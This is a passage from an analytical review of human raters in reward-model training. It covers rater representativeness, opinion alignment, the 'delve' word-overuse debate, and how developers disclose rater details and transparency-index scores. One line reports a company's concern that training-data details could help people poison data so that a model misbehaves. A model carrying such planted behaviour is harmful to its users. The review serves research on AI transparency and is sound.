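InstructGPT's tests on held-out raters, who had supplied no training data, seem to suggest that the choice of raters matters little. These raters liked the model about as much as the original raters did. Reward models were only 2.8 percentage points less accurate on raters whose data they hadn't been trained on, though that drop is too large to be due to chance alone.

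Neither test shows what would happen with a different population. The held-out raters came from the same vendors, and the largest InstructGPT beat GPT-3 85% of the time, so wide a margin that people with quite different values would usually choose the same winner. In the reward-model test, the researchers left out about eight of the 40 raters at a time, so every group probably had a similar mix unless the raters were sorted by background. Leaving out everyone from one country, or everyone over 40, would be a harder test. Ouyang and colleagues call for more work on broader groups and on prompts where people disagree.

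They also had only one person judge most comparisons, which made it hard to find those prompts. They suggest that if a text mainly affects a minority, it may be right to give raters from that minority more weight than the average rater. That would require knowing who made each choice and having enough raters from the group.

### Representative raters and the answers they see

Kirk and colleagues' 2024 PRISM dataset contains raters' conversations with 21 language models and details about each rater, including age, education, religion and region. The researchers sought a demographically balanced group and encouraged conversations about values.

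Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, argue that varied raters are not enough if the answers they choose between are all alike. Suppose a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If every reply is secular, a religious rater can only pick the best secular reply, and the reward model learns nothing about the preference for a religious one.

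To find out how common this is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people through the polling company YouGov, with nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts in a local language and chose one of four answers to each. For most prompts, the researchers had picked three of the answers to cover a difference in values, such as traditional versus secular values, or an emphasis on security versus individual self-expression. Two of these answers took opposite sides and the third was balanced. The fourth answer came from Meta's Llama model.

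The researchers scored each choice as 0, 0.5 or 1 on the relevant contrast and averaged the scores for each person. People differed widely within every country, though most were near the middle. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used GPT-4o to judge which way the answers leaned. In English, all the models leaned towards secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of people had scores within the range the models covered.

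Part of the variety among people is probably noise. Each person made only about seven choices on each contrast, and fewer counted because the main analysis left out choices of the Llama answer. If everyone had clicked at random, people's averages would still have varied around 0.5, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.18. The 41% may therefore exaggerate how far people's settled values differ from the models' answers. This noise doesn't affect the finding about the models, which concerns the answers they offered. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt independently, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time, on average, and at least one emphasised security 30% of the time.

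To fix this, the researchers asked a model to write all four answers together and make them "represent diverse values". The share of prompts with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a security-minded one rose to 53%. They also tested four ways of moving a model towards each set of values. All four methods did poorly with PRISM's original answers, even though these came from 21 different models, and did better with deliberately varied answers written by a single model.

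They used this method to build Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged the same answers for more than 2,500 of the prompts, so other researchers can study how opinion divides on a single question. Raters also explained 44% of their choices in writing.

### Whose opinions reward models match

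Reward models can also be tested directly on opinion surveys. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven open reward models score every possible answer to 493 questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans. Yang converted each model's scores into percentages with the same exponential formula that reward models use for preferences, and compared them with the answers of 60 demographic groups:

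match = average over questions of [ 1 − W / (N − 1) ]

N is the number of possible answers. W measures how far apart the two sets of percentages are, and counts a difference between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree" as larger than one between neighbouring answers. A match of 1 is perfect.

How well a reward model matched people in general depended mostly on the model. But the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, tended to be similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67 between rankings. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Yang also tried to steer the models towards a chosen group through the prompt and found no evidence that this worked.

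The rankings could also be similar because the reward models give every answer nearly the same score. Such a model's percentages are almost equal, so it best matches the groups that are most evenly divided. For example, on a question with four ordered answers, a model that gives each answer 25% has a match of 0.93 with a group that splits 30, 30, 20 and 20, but 0.70 with one that splits 60, 25, 10 and 5. Reversing the order of either group's percentages would reverse which answers it leaned towards but leave the match the same. Several such models would therefore rank the groups alike without favouring any group's views.

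Yang's results also don't show where the opinions came from. A reward model starts as a language model that has already absorbed opinions from its training text, and the raters' choices only adjust it. To measure the raters' influence, researchers would have to test each model before and after training it on those choices, as Revel and colleagues did in their audit of HH-RLHF, and know who the raters were.

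In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) looked for values in the data instead. They sorted 6,501 examples from HH-RLHF into seven categories, then trained a classifier to sort the whole dataset and two others. Seeking information and acquiring knowledge dominated all three, while justice and rights came last, at 1.76% of HH-RLHF. The researchers worry that models trained on this data will handle questions of justice badly.

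However, each category made up almost the same share of the responses that raters chose as of those they rejected. Knowledge accounted for 33.84% of the chosen responses and 33.71% of the rejected ones, and justice for 1.76% of both. A reward model learns from the difference between the two, and here there was hardly any. The classifier processed at most 128 tokens of each example, and the two versions of a conversation are identical until the last reply, so it must often have classified the same text twice. For WebGPT, the researchers classified the first answer to each question whether or not raters had preferred it. They therefore measured mainly what people talked about. The results still reflect something about Bai and colleagues' raters, who wrote the messages as well as judging the replies, but they show little about which values those raters rewarded.

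### "Delve" and the raters' dialect

Raters might also pass on their way of speaking. Chatbots are known for overusing certain words, and scientists who write with them have spread these words. In the abstracts of biomedical papers, "delves" rose from 0.21 uses per million words in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024. In 2024 the journalist Alex Hern suggested that such words come from the raters' own English, for example Nigerian English. On this account, "delve" sounds natural to these raters, they prefer answers that contain it, and training exaggerates the preference.

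Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, looked for 21 of these words in samples of different varieties of English and found no variety in which they were especially common. This is weak evidence against Hern's explanation, because most of the samples contain only about a million words. "Delve" appeared about 0.6 times per million words in the 2020 abstracts, so a sample of that size might contain it once or not at all. The survey of InstructGPT's raters doesn't support the explanation either, since the only African nationality it lists is Zimbabwean, but many raters didn't reply and ChatGPT's later raters may have been different people.

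They also asked 201 people in India to choose between two abstracts of the same paper, one with the overused words and one without. Overall, people had no clear preference, but when "delve" appeared in the first sentence, about 58% chose the other abstract. Some of them may have already associated the word with AI. ChatGPT had also been told to work the words in, which could have made those abstracts worse for other reasons.

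For their next experiment in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) identified words that the finished version of Llama used more than a version from before training on human preferences. "Nuanced", for example, was over 80 times as common. They generated many abstracts from the same notes and paired those that contained many such words with those that contained few, leaving out abstracts with "delve" and other notorious words. The participants were 400 people from developing countries where English is widely used, 90% of them in Africa. After the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks or answered too fast, the remaining participants chose the abstract with more of these words in 52.4% of 4,039 comparisons.

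The paper calls this highly significant, but the test it used treats every choice as independent, even though each participant made up to 20 choices. Its other analysis allows for differences between people and between abstracts, but tests whether the share is above zero, when the relevant comparison is 50%. The figures from that analysis imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, a difference that chance could easily produce.

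If the preference is real, it could matter even though it is small. A 52.4% majority implies a gap of 0.10 between the scores. With the penalty at 0.05, a policy that initially used the wordier style 10% of the time would use it 43% of the time if training reached its ideal end point.

Neither experiment tests whether dialect is the reason. Testing that would require showing the same abstracts to readers in, say, Nigeria, India and Britain and comparing their choices. Juzek and Ward mention other possible reasons. Raters tend to be young, and most of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Raters in a hurry may also take an impressive word as a sign of quality, in which case hiring raters from elsewhere would change nothing unless they also had more time.

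### Different raters for different questions

Recruiting a representative sample costs more than keeping a small trained team, and most of the sample will know little about any specialised subject. Suppose one person in 20 can recognise a dangerous dose and the rest guess. A representative sample would choose the safe answer over the dangerous one 52.5% of the time, and the reward model would learn to score the safe answer 0.10 higher. If the raters were doctors who are right 90% of the time, the difference would be 2.20.

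This is a good argument against using a representative pool for everything, but developers don't have to. Coyne recommends collecting data separately for different qualities, which would limit the extra cost to cases where it brings a benefit. People with medical knowledge would check the dose, since the answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A sample of the community would judge whether a word is offensive. The company could settle the chatbot's tone itself, because its reputation is at stake and nobody else has much claim to decide. For politically controversial subjects, Coyne favours giving authority to representatives of the public.

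Even so, getting a precise answer to every question would be expensive. To estimate within 5 percentage points what share of people find a joke offensive, a developer needs about 320 raters. With ten raters, the margin of error is about 30 points. Datasets such as Community Alignment are therefore better suited to finding patterns across many questions than to measuring opinion on a single one.

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) shows that a large and changing pool can be affordable. The researchers recruited 3,211 people in the United Kingdom, with new participants for each session, and paid them an average of £15 an hour. The study cost about £46,000, or £14 per person. Small groups wrote down their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits, and a language model drafted statements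 that the group might agree on.

Their reward model kept the participants' views separate. It read one person's written opinion along with a draft statement and predicted how much that person would agree. The researchers could then combine the predictions for a group of n people in different ways:

group score = [ (1/n) × sum of u^(1−α) ]^(1/(1−α))

Here u is one person's predicted agreement, and α sets how much weight the group score gives to the least satisfied people. At α = 0 the group score is the average, and as α grows it approaches the lowest individual score. Suppose three people would give one statement 7, 7 and 1, and another 5, 5 and 4. The first statement scores higher at α = 0, with an average of 5 against 4.67, but the second scores higher when α is large, because its lowest score is 4 against 1.

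Changing α made no reliable difference to how much people agreed with the chosen statements, perhaps because the best drafts pleased nearly everyone. But when the researchers secretly drafted a statement from only some of a group's opinions, the members whose opinions were left out were more likely to disagree with it.

A developer that collects separate data for each quality must still weigh the results against each other. An answer may be accurate and useful but offensive to some readers, yet training the policy requires a single score for it. Coyne replies that the same three roles apply to this decision, so designers, experts or the public could set the weights. But a developer that picks the role, and can change it after seeing the result, keeps the final say. Members of the public would have authority in Coyne's sense only if the developer committed beforehand to follow their decision.

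## What papers and system cards have disclosed since 2017

Outsiders can tell whose judgement a reward model reflects only if the developer describes its raters. They need to know where the raters came from, how many there were, what they earned and how the developer selected them. They also need the instructions, the agreement rates, some information about the raters' backgrounds and, ideally, their choices. Without the selection rule, for example, outsiders cannot tell whether the raters resemble the public or whether the developer screened them for agreement with its own staff.

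### Six papers from 2017 to 2022

The table compares six papers by researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic who trained reward models on human choices.

| Paper | Source of raters | Number | Pay | Screening | Instructions for the training data | Agreement | Demographics | Data released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Contractors, and the researchers for some tasks | Not given | Only a cost estimate at the minimum wage | Not described | Printed in full | Not given | Not given | None announced |
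| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Scale AI | Not given | Not given | Described, without a pass mark | Printed in full, without the labelled examples | Yes, for two of four tasks | Not given | Some of the choices |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Upwork, Scale, Lionbridge | No total, but 36 named | Hourly, no amount | Paid training with an unstated threshold | Excerpt | Yes, several figures | Survey of 21 | All training comparisons and the evaluation data |
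| Nakano and colleagues, 2021 | Upwork, Surge AI | 56 | Hourly, no amount | Paid trial, checked by hand | Link to a document | Yes | Education only | A set of comparisons |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Upwork, Scale AI | About 40 | Survey on whether it was fair | Four criteria with soft cutoffs | Priorities described; the printed excerpt is for evaluations | Yes | Survey of 19 | Model outputs on public benchmarks |
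| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | MTurk, Upwork | About 30 regulars, plus an unstated number of others | Above California's minimum wage | Spot checks of writing | Basic version, with excerpts of a longer one | Yes, one figure | Survey of both groups | Helpfulness comparisons, with the rest promised |

After 2017, researchers reported much more about their raters but less of the instructions those raters received. Only the two oldest papers print the full written instructions used to collect their training data.

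Christiano and colleagues included practical details of the contractors' work. Contractors signed up for slots in a spreadsheet, could start a robot session ten minutes early or late, and knew whom to message on Slack if the server ran out of clips. The researchers thank four contractors by name, along with "other contractors", so there were probably at least six. They don't explain how they recruited the contractors or how often the contractors agreed with one another. They estimate a cost of $36 but don't report what any contractor earned.

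The researchers did not report an agreement rate, which makes one of their results harder to interpret. On most of the Atari games, training on human choices worked about as well as training on the same number of simulated choices or slightly worse, and often about as well as training on 40% fewer simulated choices. The researchers suggest that contractors made mistakes, were inconsistent with others working on the same run, or worked at an uneven pace. If the researchers had reported high agreement, readers could have largely ruled out inconsistency.

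The robots and games did have a programmed score, though, so readers could check the final result without trusting the raters. Summaries and chatbot answers have no such score, so readers of the later papers depend much more on information about the raters.

### Instructions that readers see only in part

Stiennon and colleagues label their printed list of criteria as an excerpt. Their raters also received an introduction to Reddit, a table translating its slang, a labelled comparison and some sample interpretations of summaries, any of which could have affected their choices. A single labelled example can show raters how much inaccuracy to tolerate in an otherwise good summary, which the list of criteria doesn't specify.

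Nakano and colleagues gave their raters a video and a detailed document. The paper links to the document, but the link can stop working and the owner can change the text. The paper prints in full only the instructions for a different group, new contractors hired to compare WebGPT's answers with popular answers from Reddit. The researchers deliberately gave these contractors much shorter guidance so that they would judge more like ordinary users.

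The InstructGPT paper (Ouyang et al.) prints excerpts from the instructions given to labelers for the final evaluations. These instructions ranked the criteria differently from the ones used for training. The paper explains the difference, but a reader who mistook the excerpts for the training instructions would get the priorities backwards. The researchers also revised the instructions throughout the project, so no single version applies to all the data.

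The main text of Anthropic's paper *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggests that Bai and colleagues gave raters little guidance and expected little fact-checking. But the appendix excerpts a page of advanced instructions for the helpfulness task, in which they asked raters to check specific claims, distrust statistics and treat web links "with great suspicion".

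That page also gives examples, including one in which a user asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs and the assistant names an exact price for a particular date. The page calls this "a terrible response" because the assistant couldn't have known the price. Raters had to follow a link to reach the page, and some may never have read it, which would help explain why they often rewarded web addresses that didn't work.

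In the main text, Bai and colleagues mention the Slack channel in connection with pay and technical problems. In the appendix, they add that researchers also used it to give guidance and discuss difficult cases, so Coyne's description of it as a place for discussing hard cases is correct. The raters had more help than the main text suggests, which makes it harder to attribute their 63% agreement with the researchers to a lack of guidance.

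Raters assigned to provoke harmful responses were told in their instructions that the project was confidential and that they shouldn't share any details. Raters who follow this rule can't correct or add to what the developer publishes.

### Numbers and pay

The number of raters is of little use without some indication of how the work was divided among them. Nakano and colleagues report both for WebGPT, so readers can see how much of the data came from a few people.

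Bai and colleagues regularly sent high-priority tasks to about 30 people, roughly half from MTurk and half from Upwork. In a typical week, the MTurk workers produced 80–85% of this group's comparisons, so on average each contributed roughly four to six times as many as an Upwork worker. The researchers don't say how many people were in a second, less regular group, which mostly tried to provoke harmful responses, so readers know less about who produced the harmlessness data.

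Stiennon and colleagues thank 36 contractors by name but introduce the list with "including", so there may have been more. Naming people credits them for work that usually goes unrecognised, but it doesn't show how much each person did, and some raters might prefer not to be named publicly.

None of the six papers gives an hourly rate in its account of how the researchers hired and managed raters. Stiennon and colleagues write only that their training set took thousands of hours, so a team planning a similar project can't tell whether the raters would cost closer to $20,000 (2,000 hours at $10 an hour) or $160,000 (8,000 hours at $20 an hour).

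Bai and colleagues tried to pay everyone significantly more than California's minimum wage, which gives readers a lower limit they can look up. They also often paid bonuses to MTurk workers who ran into technical problems, because people paid by the task earned nothing for lost time. Others, such as Lyu and colleagues for HREF, have published exact pay rates.

### Surveys that only some raters answered

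Stiennon and colleagues' survey of their raters was voluntary, so its results may not represent the whole pool. Of the 21 people who answered, 13 were women. If the pool consisted of only the 36 people named in the paper, women could have made up between 36% and 78% of it, depending on how many of the 15 who didn't reply were women.

The survey was anonymous, and the researchers told raters that their answers wouldn't affect their jobs. This protects raters and probably makes them more honest, but it also prevents anyone from connecting the answers to raters' choices, for example to test whether older raters preferred different summaries. Bai and colleagues also kept their survey free of identifying information. Researchers can publish raters' backgrounds alongside their conversations if they plan for it from the start, as with the PRISM dataset.

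Nakano and colleagues write only that their contractors were generally highly educated, usually with at least an undergraduate degree. They surveyed contractors about the work three times and combined the results, which gave 41 ratings for each question. The same person could answer all three surveys, so the ratings may come from as few as 14 people.

They also asked contractors whether they had found shortcuts for doing the task faster. The answers could be more useful than the job satisfaction ratings to someone studying the reward model, because a shortcut that many raters use can become a shared bias. But the survey appendix reports only the numerical results.

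### Agreement figures that cover too much or too little

Ziegler and colleagues measured agreement on two of their four tasks, sentiment and Reddit summaries, and only on outputs of the original language model. They reported no figures for descriptive writing or for news summaries, the task where their policy copied the most. As training changed the policy, raters increasingly judged a different kind of text, on which they may have agreed more or less.

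Ziegler and colleagues often rated outputs themselves to check their models, because they trusted one another to do the task honestly. They were uneasy about publishing these ratings and included only the accuracy check on 30 summaries per policy and dataset. Their caution is understandable, since researchers who know what they hope to find make poor judges. The drawback is that all the other published human evaluations rely on raters from Scale, the company whose raters also supplied the training data. The researchers call this kind of evaluation "perilous", and they published samples of the models' writing so that readers could judge for themselves.

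A single accurate figure can also make a project's data look more consistent than it is. Stiennon and colleagues report in the main text that raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time on one subset of the data, but the figure for the full training data, 73%, appears only in the appendix. Raters agreed with each other 72% of the time on the Reddit training data and 66.9% of the time on news summaries.

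Ouyang and colleagues give only one agreement rate, 72.6%, for the raters who produced the training data, although these raters judged tasks ranging from stories to data extraction. About 46% of the reward model's prompts asked for a piece of writing and only 2% for extraction. Agreement can vary with the type of task. HREF's measure of agreement was 74% for tasks involving numerical data or extraction and 60% for open questions. At those rates, a dataset with 80% open questions and 20% numerical or extraction tasks would have 63% agreement, and one with the proportions reversed would have 71%, even if the raters were equally careful in both.

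They also encouraged raters to mark outputs of similar quality as ties, and left ties out when training the reward model. Where they report the 72.6% agreement rate, they don't explain how they counted ties, which can change such a rate by several percentage points.

The 63% agreement between raters and researchers that Bai and colleagues reported comes from a dataset that mixes two opposite tasks, choosing the more helpful response and choosing the more harmful one. The second task made up about 31% of the dataset, so a random sample of 320 comparisons would contain roughly 100 from it. Agreement might have been high on one task and very low on the other, but readers can't tell from the combined figure.

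Bai and colleagues describe checks that didn't work, which researchers often leave out. They had raters review each other's conversations, but the reviews were a poor guide to a conversation's overall quality, and people who discussed difficult topics often got lower agreement scores. The researchers also tried using people's performance as reviewers to estimate how well they conducted their own conversations, but the estimates matched the researchers' spot checks poorly. They give no figures for these tests. The description could still help another team avoid dismissing raters who take on difficult topics.

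### What a vendor keeps to itself

Researchers who hire raters through a vendor can publish only what the vendor tells them. Ziegler and colleagues describe Scale's trusted raters and hidden test items in an appendix, but add that none of these details are "exposed to customers", so an ordinary customer would have received the raters' choices without knowing how Scale had filtered them.

Even this appendix leaves out the pass mark and the number of freelancers. It mentions that Scale made "ad-hoc improvements" to its quality control over time but gives no dates, so readers can't tell from the paper whether two comparisons collected a few weeks apart went through the same checks.

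The papers' acknowledgements reflect how closely researchers worked with raters. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues thanked contractors by name. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues thanked two people and "many others at Scale" for data collection. Stiennon and colleagues named contractors again in 2020, when they built their own website and worked with raters directly.

### What released data can and can't show

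When a team releases its raters' choices, other researchers can test things the team never considered, as the audits of HH-RLHF did. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons and the ratings they used for evaluation. They also list how many comparisons came from each pair of sources, such as an early policy against a later one. About 44% of the training comparisons included a human-written summary. The breakdown is useful because raters agreed more easily on some of those pairs than on two summaries from the same policy.

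The researchers also write that they had no systematic plan for choosing which policies to sample from, and did what seemed best at the time. Nakano and colleagues describe their own sampling as ad hoc, because they reused comparisons they had collected for evaluations. Neither dataset is a balanced sample of model outputs.

Released data doesn't always match the released model. Ziegler and colleagues published trained models with 124 million parameters and some of their raters' choices, but the choices came from experiments with a 774-million-parameter model. Those choices alone aren't enough to trace the smaller models' behaviour to the raters' judgements.

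Some records in preference datasets compare a model's response with a rater's edited version of it, rather than two model outputs. During the last phase of Bai and colleagues' project, raters from Upwork could edit a response. When they did, the researchers discarded the original comparison and recorded the edited response as better than the unedited one. This assumption is reasonable and affected less than 10% of the comparisons from that phase, but a reward model trained on these records learns partly from the raters' own writing. The paper discloses the practice only in its appendix.

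### Disclosures since 2023

Later documents vary widely in what they report about raters. The table gives examples, and each document may contain other relevant information.

| Document | Who the raters were | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| *Llama 2*, 2023 | People hired through vendors | Four screening tests with pass marks; about 1.4 million comparisons |
| *BeaverTails*, 2023 | 70 people from the vendor AIJet | Entry test; rule for accepting or rejecting a batch |
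| HREF, 2024 | 16 people from Prolific | $16 an hour; screening test with a pass mark |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 2025 | Human raters with search engines and AI models | 10 seconds to 5 minutes and about $0.10 to $0.70 per pair |
| Community Alignment, 2025 | People in five countries, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | 233,319 comparisons; written explanations for 44% of choices |
| *HumanAgencyBench*, 2025 | 468 people from Prolific | About five ratings per response |
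| *MultiWorldBench*, 2026 | Raters who each completed 30 practice items | Inspection of 20% of each batch |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026 | Workers engaged through data platforms | Three kinds of work, including preference selection |

Meta's researchers disclosed more about selection in 2023 than any of the six earlier teams. They gave their pass marks, so outsiders can estimate how strict the tests were, which isn't possible for Stiennon and colleagues, who didn't state their threshold. Readers still can't tell from the selection process who passed, because two vendors could apply the same tests in different countries and end up with very different pools.

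The cost per pair in the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper is useful for planning a budget, but it doesn't show what raters earned per hour. The paper gives a range of costs and a range of times without matching one to the other. A pair that cost $0.70 and took five minutes would work out at $8.40 an hour, and one that cost $0.10 and took ten seconds would work out at $36, but these are not necessarily rates that anyone earned.

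HREF, *HumanAgencyBench* and *MultiWorldBench* are benchmarks, so their raters help to test models. The descriptions of these raters show that researchers in 2024–2026 could still report pool sizes, pay or checks in a few sentences, but they don't show what the raters behind a commercial chatbot were like. Community Alignment is more relevant to commercial chatbots because developers can train reward models on it, but that doesn't mean any particular chatbot was trained using it.

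Anthropic confirmed in its 2026 system card that people still choose between outputs for the company. A reader can't tell from this statement alone how many people do this, how the platforms select them or how much their choices affect the model. Bai and colleagues answered at least some of these questions for Anthropic's 2022 assistant in their appendix.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the earlier document is a research paper about training with human feedback, while a system card covers a whole model and its safety tests. Showing that Anthropic had become less open about raters in general would also require comparing its research papers from both periods. Still, the kind of document matters little to someone who wants to know about the raters behind a current Claude model if the information isn't there.

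Reporters have supplied some details that companies' documents may leave out. 404 Media published the account of OpenAI's AI trainers, and Katya described her work for Mercor to a journalist. Such accounts can reveal cancelled projects and working conditions that a developer has little reason to publish. But one worker sees only part of a project and usually can't tell how the developer used the results, including whether they helped train a reward model.

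Lambert writes that no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the method used to collect it. Some projects have come close. Stiennon and colleagues released their comparisons, code for running their smaller models and a long account of how they worked with raters, but only an excerpt of the rater instructions. The HelpSteer2 dataset is also public, but it omits the responses on which raters disagreed most.

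## Why reporting changed and what rules now ask for

Researchers seldom explain why they report more or less about their raters. Some have explained why they changed how they work with raters, and some companies have given general reasons for secrecy, but readers have to infer how much those reasons affected what the teams published about raters.

### Why researchers began to report more

The best-documented reason for the change is the disappointing outcome of the 2019 language-model experiments. Stiennon and colleagues (2020) quote the earlier team's admission that its raters judged quality by a different standard from the one the researchers wanted the model to learn. The raters thought the policy's summaries were good, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. Stiennon's team responded by collecting comparisons in large batches and training the raters closely.

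This explains the new procedures directly, but the fuller reporting only indirectly. The 2019 paper gave readers reason to doubt results that depended on hired raters, so the 2020 team needed to show that its own raters were reliable. The team lists its agreement rates among the checks it made to ensure that raters' preferences reflected a real difference in quality. Closer contact with raters also gave the team more to report, because researchers who send text to a vendor and get back a number from 0 to 3 learn very little about the person who chose it.

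The move from robots to text probably contributed too. A summary has no programmed score that readers can check, so information about the raters became more useful. Stiennon and colleagues write that summary quality is hard to measure without human judgement, and that critics have found a poor match between people's judgements and ROUGE, an automatic measure of how much wording a summary shares with a human-written one. But the 2019 team also worked with text, and it reported neither how many raters it used nor what they earned.

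Conferences began to ask for these details slightly later. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, introduced a checklist for authors in 2021. Authors who used crowdworkers had to state whether their paper included the full instructions, the estimated hourly wage and the total spent on pay. In 2022 the reviewing system of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) adopted a similar checklist, which also covers how authors recruited people, whether the pay was adequate for where those people live, and their basic demographic characteristics.

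Neither checklist can explain the fuller reporting in 2020. The papers on WebGPT and Anthropic's 2022 assistant were preprints, outside the conference system, yet both have long appendices about raters. The InstructGPT paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2022, but its account of the raters doesn't give their hourly pay. Authors can answer "no" to a question and explain why, so the checklist is more a reminder than a rule. It may have had more influence on later academic projects, though their authors might have reported pay anyway.

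### Why companies began to report less

OpenAI gave the clearest explanation for the change in its GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023. The company declined to give further details of the model's architecture, computing power, dataset construction or training method, citing competition and the safety implications of large models. A year earlier, its researchers had described InstructGPT's raters at length. Information about raters would fall under dataset construction and training method, but OpenAI didn't explain how describing raters would help a competitor or make the model less safe.

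Other companies gave similar reasons to Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The index scores companies that build large general-purpose models on 100 questions about what they disclose. For 27 of the questions, Anthropic replied that the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected "competitive advantages and intellectual property". Google was more specific. It argued that details about training data could help people poison that data, meaning that they could plant examples to make the model misbehave. It also argued that details about computing and model design could reveal trade secrets. OpenAI's entries on human data, in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, read only "Not disclosed". (CRFM is the Stanford research centre that houses the index.)

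Competition may encourage some companies to be open. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want to know more about a model because they take on some of its risks, so openness may help these companies win customers. The three companies may also have less to lose from disclosure. IBM estimates that its 8-billion-parameter model cost about $10 million to build, while the companies that probably use the most computing power for training disclose the least about it.

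Contracts with vendors can also prevent disclosure. According to Lambert, the default terms often forbid buyers from openly releasing the data they buy. This helps explain why so few human preference datasets are public. But a contract that forbids a developer from releasing comparisons may still allow it to describe how it selected the raters. Meta hired people through vendors for *Llama 2* and published its screening tests, and OpenAI released comparisons from a project that used two vendors in 2020. Lambert also writes that vendors favour customers with large budgets or influential brands. The biggest developers are therefore in the best position to negotiate different terms.

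Reporters began to investigate working conditions at about the time OpenAI became more secretive. In January 2023, two months before the GPT-4 report, Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and sexual text for OpenAI through a vendor called Sama. Their labels helped train a filter for harmful text, which is different work from comparing a chatbot's answers. Scrutiny may have reduced disclosure, since a company that expects criticism of its pay has a reason not to publish it, but the evidence for this is mostly timing. OpenAI did not mention press coverage among its reasons, and its researchers had left out hourly rates before the story appeared. Criticism can also lead a company to publish more. In February 2023, OpenAI released part of its guidelines for reviewers after users complained that ChatGPT was politically biased.

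Some teams now use AI feedback and have no raters to describe. Lambert writes that many teams new to RLHF avoid collecting human preferences by using AI feedback or existing reward models. But the use of AI feedback can't explain why companies that still employ raters, as Anthropic did in 2026, disclose so little about them. Disclosure is also needed when teams use rubrics, because people often write or check them. To understand why a model gives cautious medical advice, a reader would need to know who wrote the medical rubrics and what guidance they had.

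Wan and colleagues link the loss of information to AI's shift from a research field to a commercial market. In one example that directly concerns raters, Meta received credit in the 2024 index for disclosing the instructions it gave to people who created data, but lost that credit in the 2025 index, which covered Llama 4. Meta had published a detailed technical report on Llama 2 but released none for Llama 4. A company that stops publishing such reports will disclose less about its raters, even if nobody there has decided to hide that information.

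### What reporting standards ask about raters

Researchers had proposed ways to document datasets before most of this happened. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with answers to a fixed list of questions, including who collected the data and how they were paid. In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018), Bender and Friedman focused more on annotators' backgrounds, asking for details such as age, gender, native language and relevant training.

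Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues designed *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) for datasets that depend on people's judgements. Teams that use it explain how subjective the task is, whose perspectives it needs, why they chose their platform, what they paid, and how they handled disagreement. Of these standards, it comes closest to covering what an outsider would need to interpret a reward model.

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil-society groups, has published guidance on hiring data workers since 2021. It advises developers to pay a living wage, run a pilot before the main project, and give workers clear instructions and a way to raise problems. The guidance is mainly about how to treat workers, so a company could follow most of it without publishing anything.

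Three questions in the 2025 transparency index are about the people who produce training data. A company has to name its five largest sources of new human data and provide the instructions it gave to each. It also has to report what the workers earn, which countries supply at least a quarter of them, and what protections they have. In a sample answer, Stanford CRFM describes an internal team in the United States paid $20 an hour and a vendor whose workers in Kenya earn 15,000 shillings a month.

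| Standard | Instructions | Pay | Who the raters are | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist, 2021 | Full text | Hourly wage and total | Not covered | Not covered |
| ACL checklist, 2022 | Full text | Amount, and whether it was adequate | Recruitment, basic demographics and location | Not covered |
| Datasheets | Not covered directly | How the team paid people | Type of worker, such as student or contractor | Not covered |
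| Data statements | Not covered | Not covered | Age, gender, language, training | Not covered |
| *CrowdWorkSheets* | Covered | Covered | Backgrounds, and why the task needs them | Covered |
| Transparency index, 2025 | For the five largest sources | Amount for each source | Main countries | Not covered |

A company could earn all three of the index's points on human data without disclosing how many raters it had, how it screened them or how often they agreed. The index also ranks sources by volume, so a small preference dataset could fall outside the top five even if it strongly influenced the model's behaviour.

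Companies can earn some points without disclosing the requested information about raters. Stanford CRFM awards the point for pay, location and protections to a company that says it doesn't know its workers' conditions. Wan and colleagues generally give credit when a company clearly explains that a contract forbids disclosure. These rules encourage companies to admit gaps and make it harder to justify a blank answer.

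### The latest transparency scores

The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but much of the fall comes from changes to the index. Only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same, and the researchers made several others stricter. They also added four companies, which scored between 14 and 32. Among the nine companies that appeared in both years, the average fell by only 5 or 6 points. IBM and Writer improved a lot, while Mistral, Meta and OpenAI dropped by 37, 29 and 14 points.

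Companies' willingness to take part fell much more clearly. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said this type of transparency wasn't appropriate for a company focused on business customers.

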